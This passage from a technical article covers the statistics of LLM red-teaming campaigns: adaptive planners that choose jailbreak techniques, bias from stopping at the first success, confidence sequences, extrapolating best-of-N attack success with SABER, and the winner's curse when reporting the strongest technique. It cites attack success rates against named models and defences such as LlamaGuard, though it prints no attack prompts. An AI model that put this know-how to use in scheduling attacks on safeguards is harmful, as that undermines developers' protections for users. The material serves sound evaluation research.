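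That adjustment is approximate because RedTWIZ's planner draws from Beta distributions, while all of these theorems assume normal draws. Han lists a full account of stability with success-or-failure results as an open problem.

### An interval for any selection rule

Guarantees based on stability apply to long campaigns. A technique with 30 attempts needs a guarantee that holds at 30, whatever the planner did. One way to get it is to treat each technique's results as a list written in advance, with each attempt revealing the next entry. The planner can decide how far down the list to read, but it cannot change the entries. An interval that is correct at every point on the list simultaneously is therefore correct wherever the planner stops.

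Khamaru and Zhang prove a bound of this kind as a step towards their main theorem. For success-or-failure results and 95% confidence, it gives

$$\hat{p}_k \pm \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{9}{4N_k}\ln\frac{(\log_2 4N_k)^2}{0.025}}.$$

At $N_k = 30$, $\log_2 120$ is 6.91. Squaring this and dividing by 0.025 gives about 1,908, whose natural logarithm is 7.55. The half-width is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.075 \times 7.55} = 0.376$. The table compares it with the half-width of the ordinary interval for a raw rate of 50%.

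| Attempts with the technique | Ordinary interval | Interval for any selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 points | ±37.6 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±21.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±7.0 points |

With 15 successes in 30 attempts, the true rate could lie between 12% and 88%. A technique needs more than 140 attempts before this interval is as narrow as the ordinary one is at 30. Covering seven techniques at once, by replacing 0.025 with 0.025/7, widens the interval at 30 attempts comparatively little, from ±37.6 to ±42.2 points.

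Using the wide interval for a standard UCB planner makes little sense, since the ordinary interval is nearly right. The wide interval is more useful when nobody recorded the selection rule, when a person occasionally overrode the planner, or when the rule is one of the unstable variants. Because it covers every sample size at once, it also holds if the decision to end the campaign depended on the results, which is how confidence sequences handle early stopping.

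The guarantee covers only the planner's choice of how many results to collect. The raw rate is still biased, but the interval is wide enough to allow for that bias. The interval does not account for the judge's mistakes. A technique the planner never tried gets an interval from 0% to 100%.

The argument also requires the entries in the imaginary list to come from one fixed distribution, so it fails if the planner picks easier goals for some techniques or if the developer updates the target halfway through. It also fails for AMT-X, because the chance of success on a turn depends on how earlier turns changed the conversation. AMT-X normally uses a technique at most once per conversation, which limits each technique to about 42 attempts per run. Even if the results were independent, the interval would be ±32 points. To get selection probabilities, the system could, on a small share of turns,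 choose at random among the techniques that pass its filters and log which techniques were eligible. The results from those turns would support a fair comparison among techniques that were eligible together, but techniques that the filters exclude would still have no data.

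## Campaigns that stop at the first success

The planners discussed so far choose the technique for each attempt. In many campaigns, the number of attempts per goal also depends on the results, because the tester moves on once an attack works. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this design. For each goal, a planner ranks 30 fixed techniques, and the system tries them in that order until one succeeds or five have failed.

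The experiments use 100 goals from JailbreakBench, a public list of harmful requests, and three targets: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma-4-26B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 behind three defences, including LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens requests and replies. They compared four planners. The simplest always tries the techniques in the same order, from the highest to the lowest success rate in an earlier test on 50 other goals. Another has a language model rank the techniques for each goal, using those rates and short descriptions of the techniques. The other two learn during the campaign, one through a form of Thompson sampling and one by adjusting the language model's ranking according to each technique's record so far.

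The Thompson planner starts a technique with historical rate $h$ at Beta($5h+1$, $5(1-h)+1$), which gives the history the same weight as five attempts. A technique with a 60% record starts at Beta(4,3). Before each goal, the planner takes one draw per technique and ranks the techniques from highest draw to lowest. It keeps that ranking until the goal is finished, then adds a success or failure for each technique it tried. Because the planner learns from each goal, the order of the goals matters, so the researchers ran both learning planners on five different goal orders and averaged the results.

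These are the results for GPT-5.2 alone and behind LlamaGuard:

| Planner | Success within 1, 3 and 5 attempts | Average attempts per goal | With LlamaGuard: within 1, 3 and 5 | Average attempts per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical order | 36%, 69%, 77% | 2.60 | 3%, 19%, 19% | 4.55 |
| Language model's ranking | 39%, 74%, 79% | 2.50 | 5%, 24%, 28% | 4.28 |
| Thompson sampling | 43.2%, 69.2%, 77.6% | 2.53 | 5.4%, 17.6%, 25.4% | 4.43 |
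| Ranking plus results so far | 44.0%, 73.8%, 79.8% | 2.40 | 14.0%, 33.2%, 34.6% | 3.89 |

Without a defence, the four planners were within three points of each other after five attempts, which is less than the standard error of about four points for 100 goals. Learning made a clearer difference behind LlamaGuard, where the historical ranking was badly out of date. On the other two targets, DeepSeek and Gemma, Thompson sampling did worse than the historical order. Its first attempt succeeded on 86.2% of goals on DeepSeek, compared with 92% for the historical order, and on 49.8% on Gemma, compared with 59%. This is probably because its random draws sometimes moved a good technique down the list.

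The rate of success within five attempts needs no correction for stopping at the first success, because stopping then can't change whether a goal yields a success within five attempts. The rate still depends on both the target and the planner. If the planner learns during the campaign, the rate also depends on the campaign's length, since the planner has more experience when it reaches later goals.

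### What the log says about each technique

The success rates of the individual techniques are much harder to recover. With the historical order, each position in the list holds the same technique for every goal, and the published averages are enough to work out how many times each technique was tried against LlamaGuard. An average of 4.55 attempts over 100 goals gives 455 attempts. The first technique was tried on all 100 goals and the second on the remaining 97. The fourth and fifth were each tried on 81, because success stayed at 19% from the third attempt on. That leaves 96 attempts for the third technique.

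| Position | Goals faced | Successes | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Second | 97 | 1 | 1% |
| Third | 96 | 15 | 16% |
| Fourth | 81 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 81 | 0 | 0% |

Only the first technique was tried on every goal, so only its rate is a straightforward estimate. The last two never succeeded, but the system didn't try them on the 19 goals where an earlier technique had succeeded, so each could have a success rate anywhere from 0% to 19% on the full list.

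This is one of three distortions that stopping at a success can produce. The simplest occurs when a tester repeats a single technique until it works. If the technique succeeds with probability $p$ and the first success comes on attempt $N$, its raw rate is $1/N$. Shin and colleagues give the average:

$$E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

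When campaigns stop at the first success, a technique with a true success rate of 10% has an average recorded rate of 25.6%. One campaign in ten succeeds on the first attempt and records 100%, which alone adds ten percentage points to the average. Campaigns that first succeed on the second attempt record 50%, those that first succeed on the third record 33%, and so on, which raises the average further. If the tester gives up after five failures and records 0%, the average is still 20.3%.

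Dividing all successes by all attempts removes this bias when every goal is equally hard. Shin and colleagues prove that expected successes equal $p$ times expected attempts even when the decision to stop depends on the results, so the pooled rate converges to 10%. But pooling causes a different error when goals vary in difficulty. Suppose one technique succeeds with probability 0.9 on half the goals and 0.1 on the other half, and each goal gets up to five attempts.

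| | Easier half | Harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average attempts per goal | 1.11 | 4.10 |
| Goals with a success | almost 100% | 41% |
| Share of all attempts | 21% | 79% |

The pooled rate is 27%, although the technique's average rate over the goals is 50%. The pooled rate is lower because easy goals end almost at once, so hard goals use up most of the attempts. Averaging the raw rates of the individual goals gives 58%, because this brings back the bias from stopping at the first success. Running more goals does not correct either figure.

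When a campaign changes techniques between attempts and stops at the first success, later techniques are tried only on goals that earlier ones failed to achieve. Suppose a technique succeeds with probability 0.9 on 45% of goals and 0.1 on the other 55%, for a true rate of 46%. If another technique always goes first, and it always succeeds on the easier goals and never on the harder ones, the second technique's logged rate will be 10%. The effect is smaller if the first technique is less certain to succeed on the easier goals. If it also has rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the second technique's logged rate will be about 17%.

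The Thompson planner learns from these distorted results. It records a failure the same way whether the technique was tried first or fifth, after four others had failed. A technique that starts low in the order therefore tends to collect failures and stay low. Choosing a backup requires the success rate after other techniques have failed, but the planner combines results from all five positions in a single Beta distribution.

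### Recovering the technique rates

Stopping at the first success doesn't bias the first attempt on each goal, because that attempt happens whatever the goal's difficulty. An analyst can therefore apply inverse-probability weighting to the first attempts alone, dividing each result by the chance that the planner would try that technique first. Under the Thompson planner, this is the chance that the technique has the highest of the 30 draws, which the analyst can compute by replaying the log.

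Using only the first attempt on each goal discards a lot of data. With 100 goals, a technique that comes first half the time and succeeds 30% of the time gets an estimate with a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the same technique came first with probability 0.01, the standard error would be 55 points. Weighting alone can't bring in the later attempts, because a technique in third place is tried only if the first two fail on that goal, and the log doesn't contain the probability that they do.

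The tester can give later techniques a known chance of running after a success by sometimes continuing the campaign. For instance, after the first success on a goal, the system could run the rest of the five attempts with probability 0.2. Each result from these extra attempts counts five times, and results up to the first success count once. In the 46% example, the first technique succeeds on 45 of 100 goals. The second technique would run on about nine of these and succeed on 8.1, which count as 40.5. It also succeeds on 5.5 of the other 55 goals, for a total of 46. If the planner orders the techniques at random, the analyst must also divide each technique's total by the chance that it is among the first five.

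Against GPT-5.2, this would raise the Thompson planner's average from 2.53 attempts per goal to about 3.02. Running all five attempts on every goal would nearly double the number of attempts, but the tester wouldn't need weights to correct for early stopping. Behind LlamaGuard, where most goals use all five attempts anyway, it would add only 13% more attempts. The tester can still calculate success within one, three or five attempts afterwards. All of these methods assume that each attempt starts afresh, so that a failed attack doesn't make the next one easier or harder.

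Trying the techniques in a new random order for each goal would also provide good data, because the first attempts would estimate the equal-weight rate over all 30 techniques. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* includes a test without historical rates, in which the simplest planner uses a random order, but the results don't fit a new order for each goal. Against DeepSeek, that planner succeeded on 15% of goals at the first attempt and 72% within three. With a new order each time, every position would have the same average rate, so three attempts could succeed on at most about 45% of goals. The planner apparently used one random order for all 100 goals. If so, the 15% is the rate of whichever technique came first, and part of the reported benefit of historical rates comes from the luck of that order.

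The researchers seem to have the true rates already. They measure a goal's difficulty by the share of all 30 techniques that fail on it, which takes 3,000 attempts per target or defence, compared with about 250 for one Thompson campaign on GPT-5.2. They could use those 3,000 attempts to check each of these corrections against real results.

### Ending the whole campaign early

An analyst may also watch the results come in and end the whole campaign once they look convincing. An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the sample size was chosen beforehand. If the analyst computes the interval at five equally spaced points, there is about a 14% chance that at least one misses the true rate, and computing it more often raises that chance further.

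A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t, U_t]$, one after each attempt, with the stronger guarantee

$$P\bigl(L_t \le p \le U_t \text{ for every } t\bigr) \ge 0.95.$$

Since all the intervals are correct together in at least 95% of campaigns, the analyst can stop at any of them for any reason. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, explain how to build one by imagining a sceptic who bets against each possible value of the rate. For a single technique with success-or-failure results, a simple version works as follows:

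1. Take a candidate rate $v$ and give the sceptic one dollar. Before each attempt, she forecasts the chance of success from past results as $q=(s+1)/(n+2)$, where $s$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts so far.
2. A success multiplies her money by $q/v$, and a failure multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-v)$. She gains when her forecast beats the candidate.
3. If $v$ is the true rate, the average multiplier is $v\cdot\frac{q}{v}+(1-v)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-v}=1$. The game is fair whatever she forecasts.
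4. Ville's inequality says that in a fair game where the player can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 1 in 20.
5. After each attempt, the interval contains every $v$ against which the sceptic has less than 20 dollars. The true rate is ever left out with probability at most 5%.

After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, her money is

$$M(v)=\frac{s!\,f!}{(s+f+1)!\;v^s(1-v)^f}.$$

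If the first attempt succeeds, $M(v)=1/(2v)$, which is at least 20 only when $v$ is 2.5% or less. A tester who stops there has a raw success rate of 100% and an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

If half of the attempts succeed, the interval extends 25.4 percentage points either way after 30 attempts, 15.5 after 100 and 5.6 after 1,000. It is wider than the ordinary interval but narrower than the general-purpose interval in the previous section, and it holds for any selection rule under the same conditions.

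Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extend the method to rates that the planner didn't sample directly, such as the overall rate $\mu_w$ under a reference mix. "Off-policy" means that one selection rule collected the data and the analyst wants to know about another. Karampatziakis and colleagues had assumed a fixed selection rule, while Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow one that keeps learning. The sceptic now bets on weighted results,

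$$Z_t=\frac{w_{A_t}}{e_t(A_t)}\,Y_t,$$

where $w_{A_t}$ is the reference weight of the technique used and $e_t(A_t)$ its selection probability. These average $\mu_w$, so her money in a bet against the candidate $v$ is

$$M_t(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(Z_i-v)\bigr), \qquad 0\le\lambda_i<\frac{1}{v}.$$

She chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing result $i$. The limit on the stake keeps her out of debt, because $Z_i$ is never negative. The lower end of the interval is the smallest $v$ against which she has less than 40 dollars. For the upper end, she places the same kind of bet on weighted failures, with $1-Y_t$ in place of $Y_t$ and $1-v$ in place of $v$. Each end of the interval is then wrong with probability at most 2.5%.

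Suppose that each of 30 techniques has a reference weight of 1/30 and the sceptic bets against $v=0.2$ with a stake of 1. A success with a technique selected with probability 0.01 gives $Z=3.33$ and multiplies her money by 4.13. A success with a technique selected with probability 0.5 gives $Z=0.067$ and multiplies her money by 0.87. Any stakes within the limit give valid intervals, but well-chosen stakes give narrower ones. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest stakes that shrink as the campaign gets longer and the weighted results get noisier. Their method also lets the analyst add running predictions, as in AIPW, but caps the predictions so that the sceptic still can't go into debt.

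Like IPW, this form needs known selection probabilities above zero, so it doesn't work for UCB. For campaigns that stop attacking each goal after the first success, the analyst would enter only the first attempt on each goal and use the attack's chance of being placed first as its selection probability.

Another version allows the target to change during the campaign, and its interval estimates the average success rate to date. The changes must not depend on which attacks the planner made. A developer who patches each technique that works breaks this condition, and the interval then describes only the average rate given the attacks already made.

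### Predicting success within 1,000 attempts

An attacker who can automate the work can make many more than five attempts per goal, but running thousands on every goal is expensive for a tester. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose SABER, a method for extrapolating from a smaller number of attempts. It applies to a single randomised attack that the attacker repeats on the same goal.

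The obvious estimate, which averages $1-(1-\hat\theta)^N$ over goals using each goal's raw rate $\hat\theta$, fails on the hardest goals. A goal with a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. Its raw rate would then be zero, and the formula would give it no chance of success for any $N$, although its true chance of success within 1,000 attempts is over 99%.

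SABER instead estimates how the success rates are spread across goals, and it assumes that they follow a Beta distribution:

1. A goal with success rate $\theta$ resists $N$ independent attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$.
2. Under a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) distribution, the density of $\theta$ is $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}/B(\alpha,\beta)$, where the Beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability 1.
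3. Multiplying the two and integrating over $\theta$ gives the average share of goals with no success: $B(\alpha,\beta+N)/B(\alpha,\beta)$.
4. For large $N$, this is close to $\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}$, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-whole numbers.

The share of resistant goals thus falls as a power of $N$, even though each goal's chance of resisting falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this happens because easy goals drop out quickly, and the average soon depends on the few with success rates near zero. They prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears only if the density of success rates $\theta$ near zero behaves like $\theta^{b-1}$. Llama 3 8B, which had not followed a power law in earlier experiments, had no such group of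 very hard goals, and the attack succeeded on every goal within the sampling budget.

The analyst finds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood from the number of successes on each goal. The version of SABER that usually performed best then needs only the estimate $\hat\alpha$ and the measured success within $n$ attempts, $q_n$:

$$\hat q_N = 1-(1-q_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

If 64% of goals have a success within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha=0.31$, the share of goals without a success should fall from 36% to $36\%\times 0.1^{0.31}=17.6\%$ after 1,000 attempts, so the predicted success rate is 82.4%. A larger $\hat\alpha$ means the success rate grows faster, although one passage in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

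Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 goals from HarmBench, another public list, with three attack methods, two targets and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per goal in each of the 12 combinations to measure the true success rates, then gave SABER a random 100 attempts per goal. Its predictions of the success rate within 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.) SABER's error rose to 2.9 points when it used only 40 of the goals. In its worst case, an attack on GPT-4.1-mini, SABER predicted 82.5% and the obvious approach predicted 67.0%, while the true rate was 88.6%.

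Of the 12 predictions, nine were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate but do not identify its cause. When the success rate is close to 100%, an underestimate that is small in percentage points can greatly overstate the number of goals that resist attack. In one case SABER predicted a success rate of 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%, so the prediction implied about ten times as many resistant goals as there were.

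The Beta assumption is a likely cause. It passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, but it implies that every goal eventually succeeds, because a Beta distribution puts no probability on a rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction $\pi$ of goals never succeeds, so that success levels off at $1-\pi$. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) used that extension for a different attack, because no single Beta distribution could fit both the goals that succeeded on almost every attempt and the large share that had no success in 100. A hundred failures can't distinguish an impossible goal from one with a rate of 0.1%, yet the two lead to very different predictions for 10,000 attempts.

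Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law itself is wrong. In Biroli's model, success rates across goals roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer rates extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution. The share of resistant goals then eventually falls faster than any fixed power of $N$, so a method that assumes a fixed power will predict too many of them. That would explain SABER's underestimates. Biroli made 100 random variations of each of 400 goals, collected 300 replies to each variation and fitted both models. Biroli then tested their predictions against a separate run with 10,000 variations per goal and one reply to each. On two small Qwen models, SABER's Beta law typically missed the share of resistant goals by factors of 1.7 and 1.9, and the new model by a factor of 1.2.

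The new model has five parameters to SABER's two, and most of the experiments added random noise to the target's numerical input, which an outside attacker can't do. A human check also confirmed only 14% of the successes that the main judge recorded. But the new model also predicted better with a stricter judge and on goals held back from the fit. Biroli's data show a further limit on any such extrapolation. When the list of goals is finite, the hardest goal eventually determines the whole curve, so predictions for very large $N$ describe that goal more than the target.

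SABER's likelihood can be fitted unchanged to logs that stop at the first success, provided that every attempt on a goal repeats the same attack. Four failures followed by a success have probability $\theta(1-\theta)^4$ whether the tester planned five attempts or stopped because the fifth one worked. Feng and colleagues tested unequal numbers of attempts only when those numbers were set by chance, and the errors were larger than with equal numbers. A log capped at five attempts per goal would also contain very little information about goals with success rates below a few percent, and those goals determine how much further the overall success rate can rise by 1,000 attempts.

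## Reporting the strongest technique

Red teams often want a single rate for the strongest technique they found. Shukla and colleagues tested 70 techniques on 15 open-weight models and measured success on requests that their planners had not learned from. A planner first learns which techniques work best against a model, using 9,036 exploration requests, and then attacks 1,239 separate evaluation requests. The researchers used another 1,004 for tuning. The exploration set has seven times as many requests as the evaluation set, although the abstract describes it as small. The planner saves attempts by trying only one technique per request. Trying all 70 on every exploration request would take more than 630,000 attempts per model.

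In the main version, the planner stops learning after exploration. It keeps its final selection rule and draws a technique at random for each evaluation request.

| What the researchers measured | Average over the 15 models |
|---|---|
| Unmodified requests, one attempt | 44% |
| Best single technique | 73% |
| EXP3, one draw per request | 73.0% |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per request | 84.6% |
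| Best planner, success within five draws | 97% |

The one-draw rates for the two planners come from a variant whose exploration excluded the subject area under test. Excluding it changed the planners' averages by at most about six points. A planner can beat the best single technique because different models have different weaknesses. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Thompson sampling succeeded on 49% of requests, while one of the strongest techniques overall succeeded on 6%.

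The planner rates describe a mixture of techniques. An analyst can measure a single technique by its raw success rate in the evaluation phase. The planner has stopped learning by then, so its selection probabilities are constant and the raw rate needs no weighting. In a second version, the planner keeps learning during evaluation, so the bias from adaptive selection returns.

### Why the best raw rate is too high

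Suppose a team doesn't split its data. It tries ten techniques 20 times each and reports the highest raw rate, and all ten have a true rate of 30%. Any one technique has an 11% chance of nine or more successes, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is $1-0.887^{10}$, or 70%. The average of the highest rate follows from the same reasoning. The best technique has $x$ or fewer successes only if all ten do, so with $F(x)$ for the chance that one technique has $x$ or fewer,

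$$E\Bigl[\max_k \hat{p}_k\Bigr]=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{x=0}^{19}\bigl(1-F(x)^{10}\bigr)=0.46.$$

The team would report an average of 46% for a technique that works 30% of the time. An ordinary 95% interval around the best rate would miss the true rate in 16% of campaigns, and in every miss the whole interval would be too high. With 70 techniques, the average best rate would be 55%. With ten techniques and 200 attempts each, the average best rate would still be about 35%. This is the upward selection bias described earlier, which economists call the winner's curse.

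In RedTWIZ's round-robin campaign on Llama, Code Translation had the highest raw rate, with 27 successes in 29 attempts (93%). One technique was clearly weaker than the others. The remaining six, including Code Translation, succeeded in 87% of their attempts overall. If all six had a true rate of 87%, the highest observed rate among them would still average about 94%. These results therefore give no reason to think Code Translation is better than the other five.

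In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note that "the best technique's rate" can mean either the true rate of the technique the team picked or the true rate of the technique that is really best. Suppose techniques A and B have true rates of 40% and 30% and get 20 attempts each. The higher raw rate averages 42%, about two points above A's true rate. But the team picks B about a quarter of the time, so the technique it picks has an average true rate of only 37.5%, and the raw figure overestimates that by nearly five points. The difference between the two errors is the regret, which is the 2.5 points of true rate lost on average because the team sometimes picks B.

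Researchers don't always report whether they chose the strongest technique on the same goals they used to measure its success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the two cases in their catalogue of success rates. They give GPTFuzzer, an automated attack, as an example of choosing and measuring on the same prompts. Its "Top-1" rate is the highest that any of its attack templates achieved on the test set.

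### Fresh attempts

Separate data remove the bias for a simple reason:

1. Hold all the exploration results fixed. This also fixes the technique $k$ that the team chose.
2. Each new attempt with $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$, however lucky $k$ was during exploration. The new raw rate therefore averages $p_k$.
3. The same is true whichever technique the team chose, so the choice causes no bias.

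The argument holds even if a person chose the technique by a rule that nobody wrote down, but it requires the team to report the new rate whatever it is. If the team tests five finalists on fresh data and reports only the best, some of the bias returns. Shukla and colleagues' 97% is the highest of several planners' results on the evaluation set. The bias there is probably small, because a rate of 97% on 1,239 requests has a standard error of half a percentage point.

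The fresh goals must also come from the distribution the team cares about. Shukla and colleagues checked their evaluation requests by hand but not their exploration requests, and the two sets differ in difficulty. Without any technique, the models complied with 56% of all requests but only 44% of the evaluation set. The best technique averaged 79% on all requests and 73% on the evaluation set. Harder goals explain that drop better than a winner's curse does, since each technique had thousands of results per model.

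A fresh sample gives an accurate success rate for the chosen technique, even if that technique was a poor choice. To show the risk of choosing from little data, Shukla and colleagues tried all 70 techniques on 129 exploration requests for Llama 3.1 70B and took the best. They looked for an order of requests that would mislead this method, and the technique it picked succeeded on only 5.1% of the evaluation set. Thompson sampling, given the whole exploration set in the same order, achieved 67.2%.

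Cross-fitting makes fuller use of a fixed log. The analyst splits the data in half, chooses a technique with one half and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting was the best way to reduce bias in the chosen option's estimate when the options were equal or moderately different. When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected average did best because luck rarely affected the choice. The drawback for a red team is that the analyst may choose a different technique with each half, and the average then doesn't estimate the success rate of either technique.

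### Intervals for a winner

A team that can't collect fresh data, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model, can still adjust the interval. With ten techniques, the simplest way is to compute a 99.5% interval for each. All ten intervals then contain the true success rates in at least 95% of campaigns, so the winner's interval is correct at least that often. If the winner succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts, its interval runs from 36% to 64%, compared with 40% to 60% for the ordinary 95% interval. A confidence sequence needs the same adjustment because it accounts for early stopping but not for choosing among techniques.

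Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, construct intervals that are valid given which option won. Suppose the winner's raw rate is $x$ and the runner-up's is $r$. The winner's raw rate had to exceed $r$, or the team would be reporting another technique. If the raw rate normally varies around the true rate $p$ with standard error $\sigma$, the chance of a result at least as high as $x$, given a win, is

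$$\frac{1-\Phi\bigl((x-p)/\sigma\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((r-p)/\sigma\bigr)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The conditional interval contains every $p$ for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The table shows the result for a winner with a raw rate of 50% and a standard error of five points.

| Runner-up's raw rate | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
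| 30% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 40% | 40% to 60% | 38% to 60% |
| 45% | 40% to 60% | 30% to 60% |
| 49% | 40% to 60% | 0% to 57% |

With a clear winner, the correction almost vanishes. With a near tie, the interval tells the team very little. A technique with a true rate far below 49% would hardly ever get a raw rate above 49%, but when it did, the result would almost always be just above. A narrow win is therefore compatible with very low true rates. For such rates, the formula is close to $e^{-(x-r)(r-p)/\sigma^2}$. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives the lower end of the interval:

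$$p\approx r-\frac{3.7\,\sigma^2}{x-r}.$$

As the lead $x-r$ shrinks to zero, the lower end of the interval falls without limit if the outcome has no lower bound. For a success rate, it can't fall below 0%.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes the same weakness in terms of tests. It considers a team that wants to show, at the 10% level, that the winner's rate exceeds some benchmark. The conditional test requires the winner's p-value to be less than a tenth of the runner-up's. If the runner-up has a p-value of 0.001, the winner needs one below 0.0001. Strong evidence for the runner-up thus makes it harder to establish that the winner works. A simultaneous test of ten techniques would accept any p-value below 0.01.

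Andrews and colleagues' hybrid interval limits how far the conditional interval can extend. The analyst uses part of the 5% error allowance, say half a percentage point, to build simultaneous intervals for all the techniques, then restricts the conditional calculation to true rates inside the winner's simultaneous interval. With ten techniques, this would stop the interval in the table's last row from extending below about 33%.

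The hybrid interval stays slightly wider than the ordinary interval even when the winner is obvious, because part of the error allowance has already been used (*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024). With the half-point split, the difference is only about 2%. The hybrid's guarantee is also weaker, because it covers the true rate often enough over all campaigns but not necessarily among the campaigns that a particular technique wins (*Infer-and-widen, or not?*, 2024). Berman and colleagues found the hybrid interval too wide in their simulations.

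*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) instead adds randomness to the choice itself. The analyst usually picks the leading technique but sometimes a close rival. When the results are close, the choice then reveals less about the data, which leaves more information for estimating the success rate. The intervals do not rely on normally distributed results. The team has to accept a small risk of reporting the second-best technique.

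Andrews and colleagues' methods were designed mainly for data whose allocation was fixed in advance, so they suit a round-robin stage like RedTWIZ's 200 probing attempts. After an adaptive stage, they also require the raw rates to be close to normally distributed, which is doubtful under Thompson sampling when techniques are nearly tied.

### Using the last batch

Many campaigns run in batches, and the planner updates its selection probabilities only between batches. *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (Chen and Andrews, 2026) starts from a simple analysis of such campaigns that uses only the last batch. Before that batch begins, the team must decide that it will be the last and which technique to report. The last batch is then a fresh sample, and the ordinary interval is valid for large batches, however the planner or the team made its earlier decisions.

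This discards most of the data, but Chen and Andrews prove that no method can do better without some restriction on how the team makes its decisions. An analyst who knows nothing about how the team decides must assume that any feature of the earlier results could have influenced the choice.

They then add a mild restriction, which they call location invariance. It requires that the planner and the team would have made the same decisions if every technique's raw rate had been five points higher. Rules that only compare techniques with each other, such as epsilon-greedy, meet this condition, but stopping as soon as some technique passes 50% does not. Thompson sampling with Beta distributions meets it only approximately, because its draws vary less when rates are close to 0% or 100%.

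Under this restriction, the analyst can use one more number from the earlier batches, which is their overall raw rate if all techniques have the same variance $\sigma^2$ per attempt. In that case, with $N$ earlier attempts, the overall rate has covariance $\sigma^2/N$ with each technique's raw rate, so its covariance with the difference between any two raw rates is $\sigma^2/N-\sigma^2/N=0$. The decisions depended only on such differences, so they carry no information about the random error in the overall rate.

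Including the overall success rate from the earlier batches can narrow the interval considerably. Suppose the earlier batches used A 600 times and B 200 times, the last batch used A 150 times and B 50 times, and both rates are near 50%. The last batch alone gives an interval for A of ±8.0 points. The overall rate in the earlier batches estimates three-quarters of A's rate plus one-quarter of B's, and combining it with the last batch narrows the interval to ±5.1 points. An ordinary interval from all 750 attempts with A would be ±3.6 points, but its coverage would be unreliable.

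Chen and Andrews also derive narrower intervals for cases where the analyst knows the exact rule and can write it as linear inequalities. Epsilon-greedy selection followed by reporting the leader is one such case. Their simpler method also applies to a pilot study followed by a main study, even if the team designed the main study informally after looking at the pilot.

### Techniques that fool the judge

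Fresh attempts remove the effect of luck, but if the same judge scores them, its mistakes remain. With $p$ for the true rate, $s$ for the judge's sensitivity (TPR) and $f$ for its false-positive rate (FPR), the first section's formula for the average recorded rate is

$$r=sp+f(1-p).$$

Compare two techniques that produce different kinds of failure, with $s=0.95$ for both:

| | True rate | False-positive rate | Recorded rate |
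|---|---|---|---|
| Technique G | 10% | 35% | 41% |
| Technique H | 30% | 2% | 30% |

H is three times as effective, but G has the higher recorded rate. A planner learns from recorded successes, so it will favour G. In a campaign of 1,000 attempts with only these two techniques, UCB1 would use G about 770 times. The log would show about 384 successes, although only about 146 attempts would really have succeeded. Using H throughout would have produced 300 real successes.

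Reweighting doesn't correct the judge's errors, so G's rate would still be 41%. Splitting the data doesn't correct them either. In Shukla and colleagues' study, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored both exploration and evaluation. It agreed with about 94% of the labels in a validation set, some of which came from another AI model. Gemma 3 27B was also one of the 15 targets. The researchers argue that judging a reply is a different task from answering a request, but they do not report the judge's error rates by target or technique.

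Chouldechova and colleagues used their repeated Llama 2 responses to test the effect of having one judge both select and score responses. In one analysis, the judge looked for a success among all the responses to a prompt. In the other, a separate scoring model picked the most promising response and the judge scored only that one. The success rate was only modestly lower in the second analysis.

The scorer had the same kind of training as the judge, on different data from the same source, so the two models probably make many of the same mistakes, which makes the result less reassuring. The drop is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from avoiding the judge's false positives and some from the scorer missing real successes.

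Judges that use different methods can disagree much more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of prompts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the ranking of the two targets.

### Correcting with human labels

If $s$ and $f$ are known, solving the formula for $p$ gives the correction:

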